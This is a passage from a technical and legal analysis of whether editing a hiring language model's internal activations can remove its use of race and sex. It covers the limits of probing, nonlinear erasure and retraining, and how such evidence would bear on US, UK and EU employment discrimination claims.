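Wang and colleagues also studied the activations inside Olmo-3-32B. They changed one label on a candidate's résumé, such as "male" to "female", and measured how much the resulting change at each layer pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. In the final layers, alignment training had strengthened the push in favour of women and Black candidates and added a slight push against disabled candidates. An edit for race and sex is not designed to correct the bias against disabled candidates, so a company that copied Karvonen and Marks's method could still penalise them.

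A model may also hold an association that does not show in its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in three open models. They compared activations on statements from experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and from beginners, and used the difference as a direction for expertise. They then asked the models work questions from 20 professions and added a line such as "I'm a woman". The user's stated race, sex or income often shifted the activations along this direction, though the pattern varied by model. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or sex.

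Fuentes and Mueller raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6% by pushing its activations one way along the expertise direction, and lowered it to 24.8% by pushing them the other way. Without any push, they found no significant differences by race or sex in hiring rates or expertise scores on the 111 IT résumés. Their evidence for a hidden bias therefore comes mainly from the question-answering task. That evidence is a reason to test a model in new situations, but it doesn't prove that the model's hiring decisions are biased.

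### Newer models

Most of the models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now old, and later audits generally find smaller gaps. Gao and colleagues found that every model they tested from 2024 onwards either had no significant race gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3 points. Most of these models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or sex. However, the prompts Gao and colleagues used named the employer, job and location but didn't describe the company's culture, so they resemble the bare prompts in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias.

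*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026) covers two more recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the applicants' demographic details had no statistically significant effect on the scores or ranks these models gave them. It did change who made the shortlist, but no more than rerunning the same model on the same applications did. According to the paper, this does not prove that a model is unbiased, because random variation between runs can hide a real effect.

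A newer model may show no measurable gap even before the edit. That would be good news for the logistics company, but comparing results before and after the edit could not then show that the edit did anything. None of these later audits repeats the internal edit on a newer model, so the best evidence that the edit works still comes from four open-weight models released by early 2025.

### Matched pairs and real applicants

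All these experiments gave the groups the same qualifications by design. Karvonen and Marks put different names on the same résumés, and Nguyen and Tan drew grades and experience at random, regardless of race. The edited Mistral model selected about 33% of both Black and White applicants for interviews, using the same résumés for both groups. These rates do not predict selection rates among real applicants, whose education, work history and licences may differ between groups.

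The warehouse model that recommends only forklift drivers would pass any of these tests with a gap of zero, even though it recommends a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants for interviews.

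## Why the attribute can survive its removal

Karvonen and Marks neutralised one direction for race and one for sex, and the gaps in their tests almost closed. Information about both attributes can remain after such an edit, because a résumé often signals them several times and a network can hold them in several places or forms. A company that has deleted one signal therefore cannot assume that the information is gone.

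### Many weak cues in the résumé

Suppose a résumé contains fifteen small cues to the applicant's sex, such as a sports club, a choice of school subjects or a career break. Each cue points to the right sex for 65% of applicants. Suppose also that the cues are independent, so that among applicants of the same sex one misleading cue doesn't make another more likely. A program that follows the majority of the cues is wrong only when at least eight of them mislead it at once. Its chance of being right is

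sum over k from 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(15 − k) ≈ 0.89

where C(15, k) counts the ways in which exactly k of the fifteen cues can be right.

If an employer deletes four of the cues, this figure falls only to about 85%, because the majority of the other eleven is still usually right. With only three cues left, it would be 72%.

Cues on real résumés are rarely independent. The same women may list both the rugby club and the single-sex college, in which case the second cue adds little to the first. If all fifteen cues always agreed, together they would be right 65% of the time, no better than one alone. If they formed five unrelated sets of three, and the cues within each set always agreed, they would be as accurate as five independent cues, or right about 76% of the time.

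But correlation also makes deletion less effective. With five sets, the employer could delete four cues and a program that gave each set one vote would still be right 76% of the time, as long as every set kept at least one cue.

An internal edit can avoid this search if the network merges all the cues into one signal for sex, as the college test suggested it does for race. The edit fails if the network also represents the attribute in a form that the edit does not change.

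### Signals that a linear edit leaves untouched

Suppose two activations together record an applicant's sex. The pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for men and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for women, and all four patterns are equally common. Each activation is 1 for half the men and half the women, so neither one alone helps predict sex. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0).

The difference between the means is zero here, so affine concept editing finds no direction and LEACE would leave every point where it is. A linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than a constant guess, as Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies, although a flat boundary drawn by hand to separate the (1, 1) corner would still classify three of the four patterns correctly. The company could truthfully report that it ran LEACE and that a linear probe then failed to detect the attribute.

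Yet multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A later layer can make the same distinction in simple steps. It computes the sum of the two numbers and the negative of that sum, replaces any negative value with zero, and adds the two results. This gives 2 for every man and 0 for every woman, and the rest of the network can use that value like any other activation.

Real activations also carry signals that linear edits don't remove. Avitan and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on activations from 13 language models after applying LEACE. The probes still identified gender correctly 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Their accuracy was 88.9% on Llama-3.2-3B but no better than guessing on Gemma-3-12B, so a company can't rely on a result from somebody else's model.

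In the four-pattern example, the groups differ in how the two numbers vary together. The correction for spread in MANCE++ would remove this difference, but only by deleting both numbers. On the 13 real models, LEACE plus that correction still left the average at 68.7%, so most of the remaining signal lay outside the two directions that the correction deletes.

A linear edit can also fail when a second classifier uses the first one's output. Belrose and colleagues note that when a linear classifier turns its scores for several categories into probabilities, a second classifier that uses those probabilities may recover the erased attribute. An employer would have this arrangement if one program rated applicants' suitability for several jobs and another used the ratings to choose whom to interview.

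### What nonlinear erasure has changed

The best-known criticism of such edits is *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), in which Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that debiasing methods hid gender bias in word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words, without removing it. That criticism no longer describes the best methods. Obliviator and MANCE have reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance in many tests.

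The latest method removes gender with less loss of other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two networks. The first rewrites the activations as a new list, and the second reconstructs the original activations from that list plus a label for the person's gender. Because the label supplies the gender, the new list doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty during training discourages any statistical dependence between the two. On BERT, the accuracy of gender probes fell to about chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. On a small LLaMA model, profession accuracy with the new method was 81%, but the gender probe was still about 63% accurate.

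Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new list is fully independent of gender, the list keeps everything except gender. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is unrelated to gender. When it is related, as the forklift licence was, no method can keep all of it and erase gender completely. Training on a finite sample may also not meet the theorem's conditions, and Simai and colleagues write in their ethics statement that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

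An older nonlinear method shows the same tension. In tests of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the erased concept became steadily harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions.

### Other layers and other tokens

All these erasure results describe the activations only where the engineers made the edit. Later layers may rebuild the attribute from what is left. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this on BERT by removing linear information about parts of speech at one layer and training new probes on every layer after it. When the researchers edited one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than on the unedited model. When they edited a layer in the second half of the network, the loss was larger, at about 17 to 46 points.

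But when the researchers hid the word itself and left only its context, removing part-of-speech information at the second layer kept the accuracy of later probes between 32.7% and 42.1%. The difference is likely because later layers can use a visible word to recover its part of speech, for example that "of" is a preposition. The rugby club in a résumé could likewise allow later layers to recover a removed attribute. Some of the recovery in the experiment may also have come from nonlinear traces that the edit missed.

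A test on a model that reads images shows the effect for gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) deleted one gender direction at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, across all the tokens that represent the picture. The model then had to choose between male and female for people in four occupations. The edit moved the answers in the expected direction for all four, but the model still chose "female" for nurses 30% of the time. The paper attributes the remaining effect to gender information spread over other directions, tokens and layers.

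Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every token, which blocks much of this route, but only for the directions they chose. A signal like the four-pattern one would pass through all the layers unchanged.

### The embedding layer

A language model first looks up each token in a table, called the embedding layer, to get the token's starting list of numbers. Engineers who permanently edit a model's stored numbers often leave this table unchanged. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, measured how much the table matters by trying to erase 18 topics, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two models.

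They looked for features shared by tokens related to a topic and subtracted those features from the tokens' entries in the table. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed at most 174 entries per topic. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic fell from 84.4% to 45.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Adding random noise of matching size to the same entries lowered accuracy only to 76.9%, so most of the drop came from removing those particular features.

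These figures show that an edit confined to later parts of a model can leave in place a substantial source of the information it was meant to remove. An edit that runs at every layer while the model reads a résumé is less vulnerable to this problem, because it also acts on whatever the table has supplied along the chosen direction. The figures are about topic knowledge, which is not a protected attribute, so they do not measure how much information about sex or race the table contains.

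### Compensation after an ablation

Engineers may delete the right component and find that other components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, by replacing its output with the output it produced for a different prompt.

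In these examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the original answer. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was not trained with parts randomly switched off, so that training technique cannot explain the effect.

Later studies looked at attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models compensated when a single head was disabled, though the amount varied from head to head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a group of three heads that copy a name into the model's answer. When researchers disabled all three, two later heads that had been suppressing the answer accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads had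 contributed little before and became active only after the three were disabled.

None of these experiments deleted a direction for sex or race, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether single features show the same effect. The danger for the logistics company is therefore plausible but unproven. It is also easy to guard against by checking the model's final answers, because compensation happens before the model gives them. Karvonen and Marks counted final interview decisions, so the small gaps they report already include any compensation, which a probe at the edited layer would have missed.

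### Retraining after the edit

Companies usually keep changing their models. The logistics company might train its edited model further on last year's hiring decisions. If recruiters favoured men, any remaining trace of sex would help the model predict those decisions. Belrose and colleagues found that much of the gap in their profession classifier returned when they refitted it on edited activations.

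Suslik and colleagues tested recovery on a larger scale. They erased each topic, trained the model on a few paragraphs about it, and asked the test questions again. The table gives the results for Llama. RMU and CRISP are existing erasure methods that retrain the model. RMU makes the model's activations on the topic random, while CRISP removes the features specific to the topic from those activations. The last row shows the results of combining the embedding edit with direct edits to the model's other stored numbers.

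| Erasure method | Correct answers after erasure | Correct answers after further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and embedding edit | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and embedding edit | 26.9% | 52% |
| Direct edits and embedding edit | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU seemed to work perfectly before the further training, with a score slightly below chance. Adding the embedding edit hardly changed that score, but it cut accuracy after further training by 23 points. The first score was therefore almost no indication of how much the model could recover. The model probably learned few of the answers from the training paragraphs themselves, because the same training added only 6 points in the last row.

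A company could keep the edit running during further training, as Belrose and colleagues suggest. They leave open whether training would defeat the edit by producing a wholly nonlinear representation of the attribute, as in the four-pattern example. It is safer to repeat the tests after every update and to treat a report on last year's version as evidence about that version only.

### What a failed probe proves

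A probe that predicts sex better than chance shows that the activations contain at least as much information about sex as the probe extracts. If a probe does no better than chance, the activations may still contain any amount of that information in a form that this probe can't extract.

Searches that use other tools have the same weakness. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) examined image generators from which engineers had erased objects, styles and other content. The researchers tried to restore each concept by adding directions taken from the original model. For one erasure method, their first way of choosing directions recovered nothing, but a second recovered five concepts, including bicycles, trucks and the style of the painter Seurat. They conclude that when an audit fails to recover a concept, the result is evidence only about the directions, places and strengths it tried.

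An employer can calculate the maximum accuracy with which a person's sex could be guessed only if it knows exactly what information reaches the decision. If a simple program receives only a yes or no for the forklift licence, anyone can count how many men and women hold one and work out how often the best possible guess would be right, which was 60% of the time in the earlier example. No one can do the same count for the several thousand activations in a language model.

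### What a successful probe proves

A rejected applicant's expert has the opposite problem and must show that the model used the information a probe found. In the *Amnesic Probing* experiments, probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer of BERT when the word was visible. But the effect of deleting that information varied by layer. The deletion lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points, and slightly improved its predictions at some other layers.

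That paper's method is to remove a property and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Because deleting anything may do harm, the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The removal must also be precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that LEACE and deleting the direction between group means both passed control checks that the original method, repeated nullspace projection, failed.

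A deletion that changes behaviour much more than random deletions do is good evidence that the model used what was deleted, but a deletion that changes nothing is ambiguous. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) identified a small set of neurons in GPT-2 that a probe needed to recognise stereotypes. Disabling them barely changed the model's scores on StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotyped language. GPT-2 may never have relied on those neurons, or it may have had the same information elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because disabling it had little effect, and the same caution applies to a company whose edit to a model left all its hiring decisions unchanged.

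### Whether leftover information matters

A defender of the company can accept all of this and reply that leftover information is harmless if it doesn't affect the decisions. The reply is right about removal of use, as the forklift rule showed.

The defender has to show that the decisions ignore the leftover signal, though, and another probe can't show that. The direct test is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. In the four-pattern example, engineers would reverse the sign of one number, which turns a woman's pattern into a man's, and compare the two recommendations. In a real model nobody knows the formula, but the networks that Simai and colleagues trained could help, because they can also change the gender signal in the activations, including its nonlinear part, as though the person's gender were different. The company would count how many recommendations changed and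 compare that with how many change after random edits of the same size.

This test could mislead in two ways. If licences and sex go together in the training data, the rewriting may also alter the licence, and a changed recommendation would then prove little. The change may also be too strong. When the researchers added a female direction to Qwen2-VL instead of deleting one, its choice of "female" rose from about 22% to 100% as they increased the strength. A change far larger than any real input produces shows that a model can respond to a signal, but not that it normally does.

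A paired test on the résumés themselves avoids both problems, but it covers only the cues that the tester changes. If the model follows the majority of the earlier applicant's fifteen cues, swapping only the name and three others will often leave that majority unchanged. The model will then make the same decision twice while relying on sex both times. The tester would have to swap all the cues together, but some, such as a career break, may also reflect the applicant's experience, and swapping those changes more than sex.

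## What removal would prove in a disparate-treatment case

To win a disparate-treatment claim under Title VII, the applicant whom the logistics company rejected must prove that the company rejected her because of her sex and that it did so intentionally. She does not have to show that its model held information about her sex. Deleting the model's signal for sex mainly provides evidence about the cause of the rejection. It provides weaker evidence about intent, partly because the law is unclear about whose intent counts when a model decides.

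### What "because of" sex means

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the leading recent account of causation under Title VII, the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The statute's words "because of" set a but-for test, under which a court changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes. Events often have several but-for causes. If two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each failure may be a but-for cause. The logistics company therefore can't escape liability by pointing out that the model also marked the applicant down for a short work history.

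The Supreme Court also stressed that Title VII protects individuals, not groups. An employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine may treat men and women equally as groups, but it has violated Title VII in both cases. Equal interview rates are likewise no defence if the model rejected individual men and women because of their sex. The company therefore has a legal reason to count the matched pairs of applications that received different decisions, not just measure the net gap.

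An employer also cannot defend itself with an accurate generalisation. In a 1978 case on which *Bostock* relied, an employer required women to pay more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true and the employer was not hostile to women, but it lost because any individual woman might die as early as a man. A hiring model could learn a similar pattern, such as that women had tended to leave the company sooner. The company could not justify rejecting women by proving that the pattern was real.

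Since 1991, Title VII has also let plaintiffs meet an easier standard by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors motivated it too. Suppose the company interviews anyone who scores above 1.2. The model gives the applicant 0.9 and would have given a man with the same résumé 1.1. Neither would get an interview, so her sex was not a but-for cause of the rejection. But her sex lowered her score, so she could argue that it was a motivating factor. If she wins but the company proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court can declare the practice unlawful, order the company to stop it, and award legal fees, but it can't award damages or make the company hire her.

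This route is not open under Section 1981, an 1866 law on contracts that plaintiffs alleging race discrimination can also use. There they must prove but-for causation, as National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* explains. Under Title VII, to rebut both versions of the claim, a company must show that sex did not affect the model's scores, not just that it changed no decision.

Randomness complicates the but-for test, because a language model may answer differently each time it reads the same résumé. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, set motive aside and define the core of disparate treatment by comparing a woman's chance of a bad outcome with the chance she would have had as a man. Suppose the model rejects a woman in 70 of 100 runs, but in 50 of 100 when her résumé is changed to suggest a man. If being a woman never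 helps her, sex made the difference in 20 of the 70 rejections, or about 29%. A court that required her to show that sex probably caused the one rejection she received might rule against her, even though sex clearly affected the model's decisions. She would have a better chance if she could argue instead that sex was a motivating factor.

### Whose intention counts

A human recruiter who rejects women because they are women does so intentionally. When a model rejects them on that basis, the intent could belong to the developer who trained it or the employer who uses it, or there may be no intent at all.

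Xiang and Raji (2019) argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that intent is a human characteristic that an algorithm cannot possess, so it is highly contestable to call a program's use of a protected attribute disparate treatment. They doubt that disparate treatment applies to the non-human parts of a decision system at all. If they are right, neither the presence of a signal for sex in the model nor its deletion would show whether disparate treatment occurred.

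Harned and Wallach take the opposing view in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*. They start from express classifications, which are decisions that explicitly use a protected attribute. Courts do not require ill will in these cases, because the policy itself proves an intention to treat people differently. If an employer adopts a scoring program that takes race as an input, the program is the employer's policy. Race doesn't have to be the only consideration, and a benign purpose doesn't change the result.

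These positions are closer than they seem, because Harned and Wallach attribute the intention to the people who adopted the program, not to the program itself. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that the law should scrutinise the people who choose a model's data and objective. This approach works well for a program with a column for race, because somebody decided to include the column. It works less well for the warehouse model, because nobody told it to use sex, and it may have learned to do so from its training text without anyone at the company knowing.

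*Bostock* supports both sides on this point. The Supreme Court equated intentionally relying on an employee's sex with making a choice that would have been different if the employee's sex were different. Taken alone, that would let the applicant prove intent and cause with the same test. The Court also imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even if it never learns any applicant's race or religion. But that employer intentionally set up the rule, and the employers in *Bostock* did not dispute why they fired the three employees. The Court did not have to decide what happens when training gives a model a rule that depends on sex and nobody at the company knows about it.

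The outcome could therefore depend on what the company knew. Before anyone has examined the model, the company can plausibly deny that it intended to discriminate. If its engineers find that the model marks women down and the company keeps using it, the company is knowingly applying a criterion that uses sex.

The company might reply that knowing about an effect differs from intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of them men. The state knew the preference would exclude many women, but the Court held that this knowledge did not amount to a discriminatory purpose. This reply would work for the forklift rule, which treats licensed men and women alike. It is much less convincing for a model whose score changes when only the applicant's sex changes, because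 the model uses sex itself.

If an outside developer found the signal and never told the logistics company, the applicant would struggle to prove that the company intended to discriminate. She might do better with a disparate-impact claim, which does not require proof of intent.

### Direct evidence and the three steps

Direct evidence, such as an instruction telling the model to prefer men, proves discriminatory intent without any inference. Harned and Wallach expect direct evidence to be more common in cases about machines than in cases about people, because a program's use of race as an input is visible. They make an exception for models too complex to read, and a language model is one. An expert who finds a direction for sex must still infer that the model used it, and the court must infer that the company intended this, so a court would probably treat the direction as circumstantial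 evidence.

Courts usually assess circumstantial evidence in three steps, known as the McDonnell Douglas framework after a 1973 Supreme Court case. The plaintiff first presents a basic case. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists four elements: she has a protected trait, the employer decided against her, she was qualified, and someone without the trait did better. She can usually show all four without access to the model.

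In the second step, the employer has to give a legitimate and reasonably specific reason for its decision, but it doesn't have to prove that the reason is true. According to Harned and Wallach, it isn't enough to say that the employer chose the "best qualified" applicant. Deleting the signal for sex doesn't help much, because it rules out one reason without supplying another. "The model gave her a low score" may also be too vague. The employer could quote the model's written explanation, but such explanations often omit race and sex even when these changed the decision.

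In the third step, the plaintiff tries to show that the stated reason is a pretext. She can point to contradictions in it, a departure from the employer's own policy, or signs that the employer invented it afterwards. She would look for contradictions like the opposite judgements a model gave of the same military career for Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. If the company's policy required the edit, logs showing that it was off on the day of the rejection would also help her. But if the edit was running, and tests show that sex no longer changes the decisions, the stated reason becomes more believable.

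The plaintiff carries the burden of persuasion throughout, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The company therefore wins if the court isn't convinced that sex was a cause, even if the company hasn't proved that the edit worked.

This favours a company with good documentation. In the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), a dismissed employee alleged that the company treated colleagues of other races better. He admitted he was relying on how he and others felt. He had not sought evidence on this point through discovery, the procedure for obtaining an opponent's documents and data. Procter & Gamble produced records of his policy violations and won without a trial. An applicant who has never tested the model would be in a similar position if the company produced a detailed technical report. Kleinberg and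 colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to keep a model's components and training data available for examination.

The applicant could also offer the company's unequal interview rates as evidence of intent. The Supreme Court may soon change how much such figures prove. In October, it agreed to decide what evidence can support a claim that a neutral-looking school admissions policy is racially discriminatory, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could also affect employment cases.

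In *Ames*, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the three steps have no basis in Title VII. Two of the three judges in *Holloway* agreed, partly because they thought a plaintiff should be able to win even if the employer's stated reason was one of its real reasons. The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to reconsider the framework, most recently in October, as Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that if the Court keeps removing judge-made rules like these, courts will grant employers summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in far fewer cases, and more claims will settle or go to trial. The company would then be less likely to win summary judgment with its technical report.

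### How the same report can help either side

The report helps the company most if it shows that the edited model's decisions do not depend on sex. The report is also evidence of good faith, because a company that looked for bias and tried to remove it is hard to portray as wanting to keep women out. As the pension case shows, good intentions do not excuse a decision that knowingly used sex. They can still reduce the damages the company pays, because federal law allows punitive damages for intentional discrimination only where the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to the plaintiff's rights.

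The same report may help people whom the company rejected before the edit. To prove that the edit made a difference, the company has to describe what the model did without it. Suppose the engineers found in March that the unedited model favored men by 10 percentage points, and the company installed the edit in September. A woman rejected in June could use the March result to argue that the model used applicants' sex, and that the company knew this and kept using the model. She would still have to connect the average gap to her own rejection, for example by running the old model on her résumé. Without the March result, it would help her much less that the engineers had found a direction for sex, because a model can represent sex without using it.

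These rules give companies a reason not to examine their models, because engineers who don't look won't gain the knowledge that would make a model's bias intentional. But the applicant can run her own tests if she gets access to the model, and not knowing about the bias is no defense to a disparate-impact claim. A company that doesn't examine its model also gives up its best evidence of good faith.

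### What internal evidence adds to a paired test

A paired test is close to the but-for test in *Bostock*, because it changes the signals of sex and records whether the decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues consider the ability to run such tests a major advantage of algorithms over people, since nobody can rerun a recruiter's decision with a different applicant. An expert can run the test on the plaintiff's own résumé without any theory of how the model works. If a probe found no trace of sex in the edited model but changing the name still changed decisions, the court should rely on the paired test.

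It is hard to design a test that changes sex and nothing else. Datta and colleagues do so for a simple program by changing only the value it receives for the trait being tested. They don't imagine the same person with a different race, because that person would probably also have had a different spouse, address and job. But a résumé given to a language model has no single value to change, because the cues are scattered through the text.

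Evidence from inside the model is useful because it can reveal attributes the model has inferred. Suppose the company had removed names and pronouns and claimed that the model could not have inferred that the applicant was a woman. A probe that reads her sex from the activations produced by her résumé would undermine that claim. An expert could then change the signal for sex in those activations and compare the recommendations, without identifying which details in the résumé produced it. However, the change may also alter information about her qualifications.

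People have sometimes found the cue in simpler systems. Harned and Wallach describe a hiring program that Evolv built for Xerox. The program did not receive applicants' race, but it identified the distance between home and office as a good predictor of how long an employee would stay. Because that distance can reveal a great deal about race, Xerox had it withheld too. People may not notice an equivalent cue in a language model, where it could be a combination of many phrases.

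Internal evidence can also extend the results of a paired test to untested résumés. A company might receive 20,000 applications and test only a few hundred. If the tests show that a direction carries the effect of sex, and the edit neutralises that direction in every résumé, the company has a reason to expect similar results for the rest. But this is an inference from a sample, and Karvonen and Marks's results still varied between prompts after the edit. The company would have a stronger case if it also tested résumés unlike those its engineers used to design the edit.

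### Bias in favour of Black or female applicants

The hiring experiments mostly found gaps in favour of Black and female applicants, so the plaintiff could well be a White man. Until 2025, five federal appeals courts had held or suggested that plaintiffs from majority groups also had to show, at the first step, "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority.

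Marlean Ames, a straight woman, worked for Ohio's youth-corrections agency. It passed her over for a management job in favour of a lesbian woman, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances", an extra requirement they applied only to members of majority groups. In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects "any individual", whether from a majority or a minority group. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling concerns only the first step of proving discrimination, so it does not make majority-group claims more likely to succeed at trial.

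A White applicant can therefore use a model's direction for race as evidence, just as a Black applicant can. He would have to show that the model used it against him, because finding the direction does not by itself show which group benefits. Suppose the logistics company discovered that its model favoured women and left it unchanged because it wanted more women in the warehouse. A rejected man would have evidence of both knowledge and purpose. Xiang and Raji warn researchers about this symmetry and ask them to consider whether they would want majority groups to use their definitions of fairness against minorities.

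### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The nearest UK equivalent of disparate treatment is direct discrimination, which doesn't require intention. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that a court looks at whether the protected characteristic was the reason for the less favourable treatment, whatever the employer's motive. The dispute over whether software can have intent therefore matters much less in the UK. A British applicant would not have to prove that anyone knew about the model's bias, and the company's good faith would not defeat her claim. The company also could not justify direct discrimination, apart from specific exceptions, several of which concern age.

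The law also covers exact proxies, which are criteria so closely tied to a characteristic that using one counts as using the other. UK courts have treated both pregnancy and the statutory retirement age, when it differed for men and women, as exact proxies for sex. EU law takes a similar approach. A model that marked applicants down for pregnancy could therefore discriminate directly, even if its general signal for sex had been removed. The forklift licence would not be an exact proxy, because many men lack one and many women have one. However, UK law does not generally forbid an employer to know or consider a protected characteristic, so an applicant would prove little by showing that the model represents her sex.

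The value of the company's evidence depends most on who bears the burden of proof. In the UK and the EU, once a claimant has established facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. In the United States, the employer only has to state a reason for its decision, and the plaintiff still has to persuade the court. Suppose the company's probes fail to find sex in the edited model, but the court is unsure whether another probe would have found it or whether the decisions still depend on sex. An American court would resolve that doubt in the company's favour. In Britain, if the burden had shifted, the same doubt would count against the company, so it would need paired tests on real applications as well as a failed probe.

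## Whether the removal could itself be unlawful

The edit that the logistics company offers in its defence could give another applicant grounds to sue. Engineers need texts labelled by race to find a model's direction for race, and the edit then changes each applicant's activations according to their position along that direction. A rejected applicant could argue that the system detects race and adjusts scores accordingly. The same argument applies to sex. In the earlier two-applicant example, the edit lowered the man's score by 0.4 points and raised the woman's by 0.4.

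### The law against adjusting results by race or sex

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, note that the ban applies even when the purpose is affirmative action. A court would first have to decide whether a model's rating of a résumé is such a test. If it is, the company could not excuse an adjustment by showing that the adjustment had made hiring fairer.

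In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The results would have led it to promote White and Hispanic candidates but no Black ones. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment of the successful candidates. To justify this, the city needed "a strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and it had none.

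Scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* reaches. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, consider an employer that finds its screening model selects White applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. They think a court following *Ricci* could treat retraining or replacing the model to narrow the gap as racial discrimination.

*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) reads the case more narrowly. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam that the city had promised to use, whereas future applicants have no claim on an employer's old methods. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. If Kim is right, the logistics company should install its edit before inviting applications. If it scored the applicants, disliked the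 racial balance, switched on the edit and scored them again, it would be much closer to New Haven's position.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that the Court decided the case under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private companies. The Court also objected specifically to using race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants. But the paper concedes that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

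That decision has since become more influential. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court narrowed when voting-rights law calls for a race-conscious electoral map, and five weeks later it referred to "our colorblind Constitution". In June, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, partly because they pressure employers to make race-based decisions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. The firm still advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions, and an edit along a race direction is arguably such a policy.

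Banks and colleagues think the logic of *Callais* would allow an employer to take race into account only to counter intentional discrimination. The logistics company might meet even that standard if paired tests had shown that its unedited model scored people lower because of their race. That argument would depend on whether a model's use of race counts as intentional, which is disputed. An employer whose only aim was equal selection rates could not make this argument.

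### Equal selection rates through inferred sex

The main evidence that a model's internals can show unlawful discrimination comes from models trained towards equal selection rates. Developers use the protected attribute to train these models but withhold it when the models make decisions. Many machine-learning researchers had assumed that using such a model could not be disparate treatment, because the model makes its decisions without receiving the attribute.

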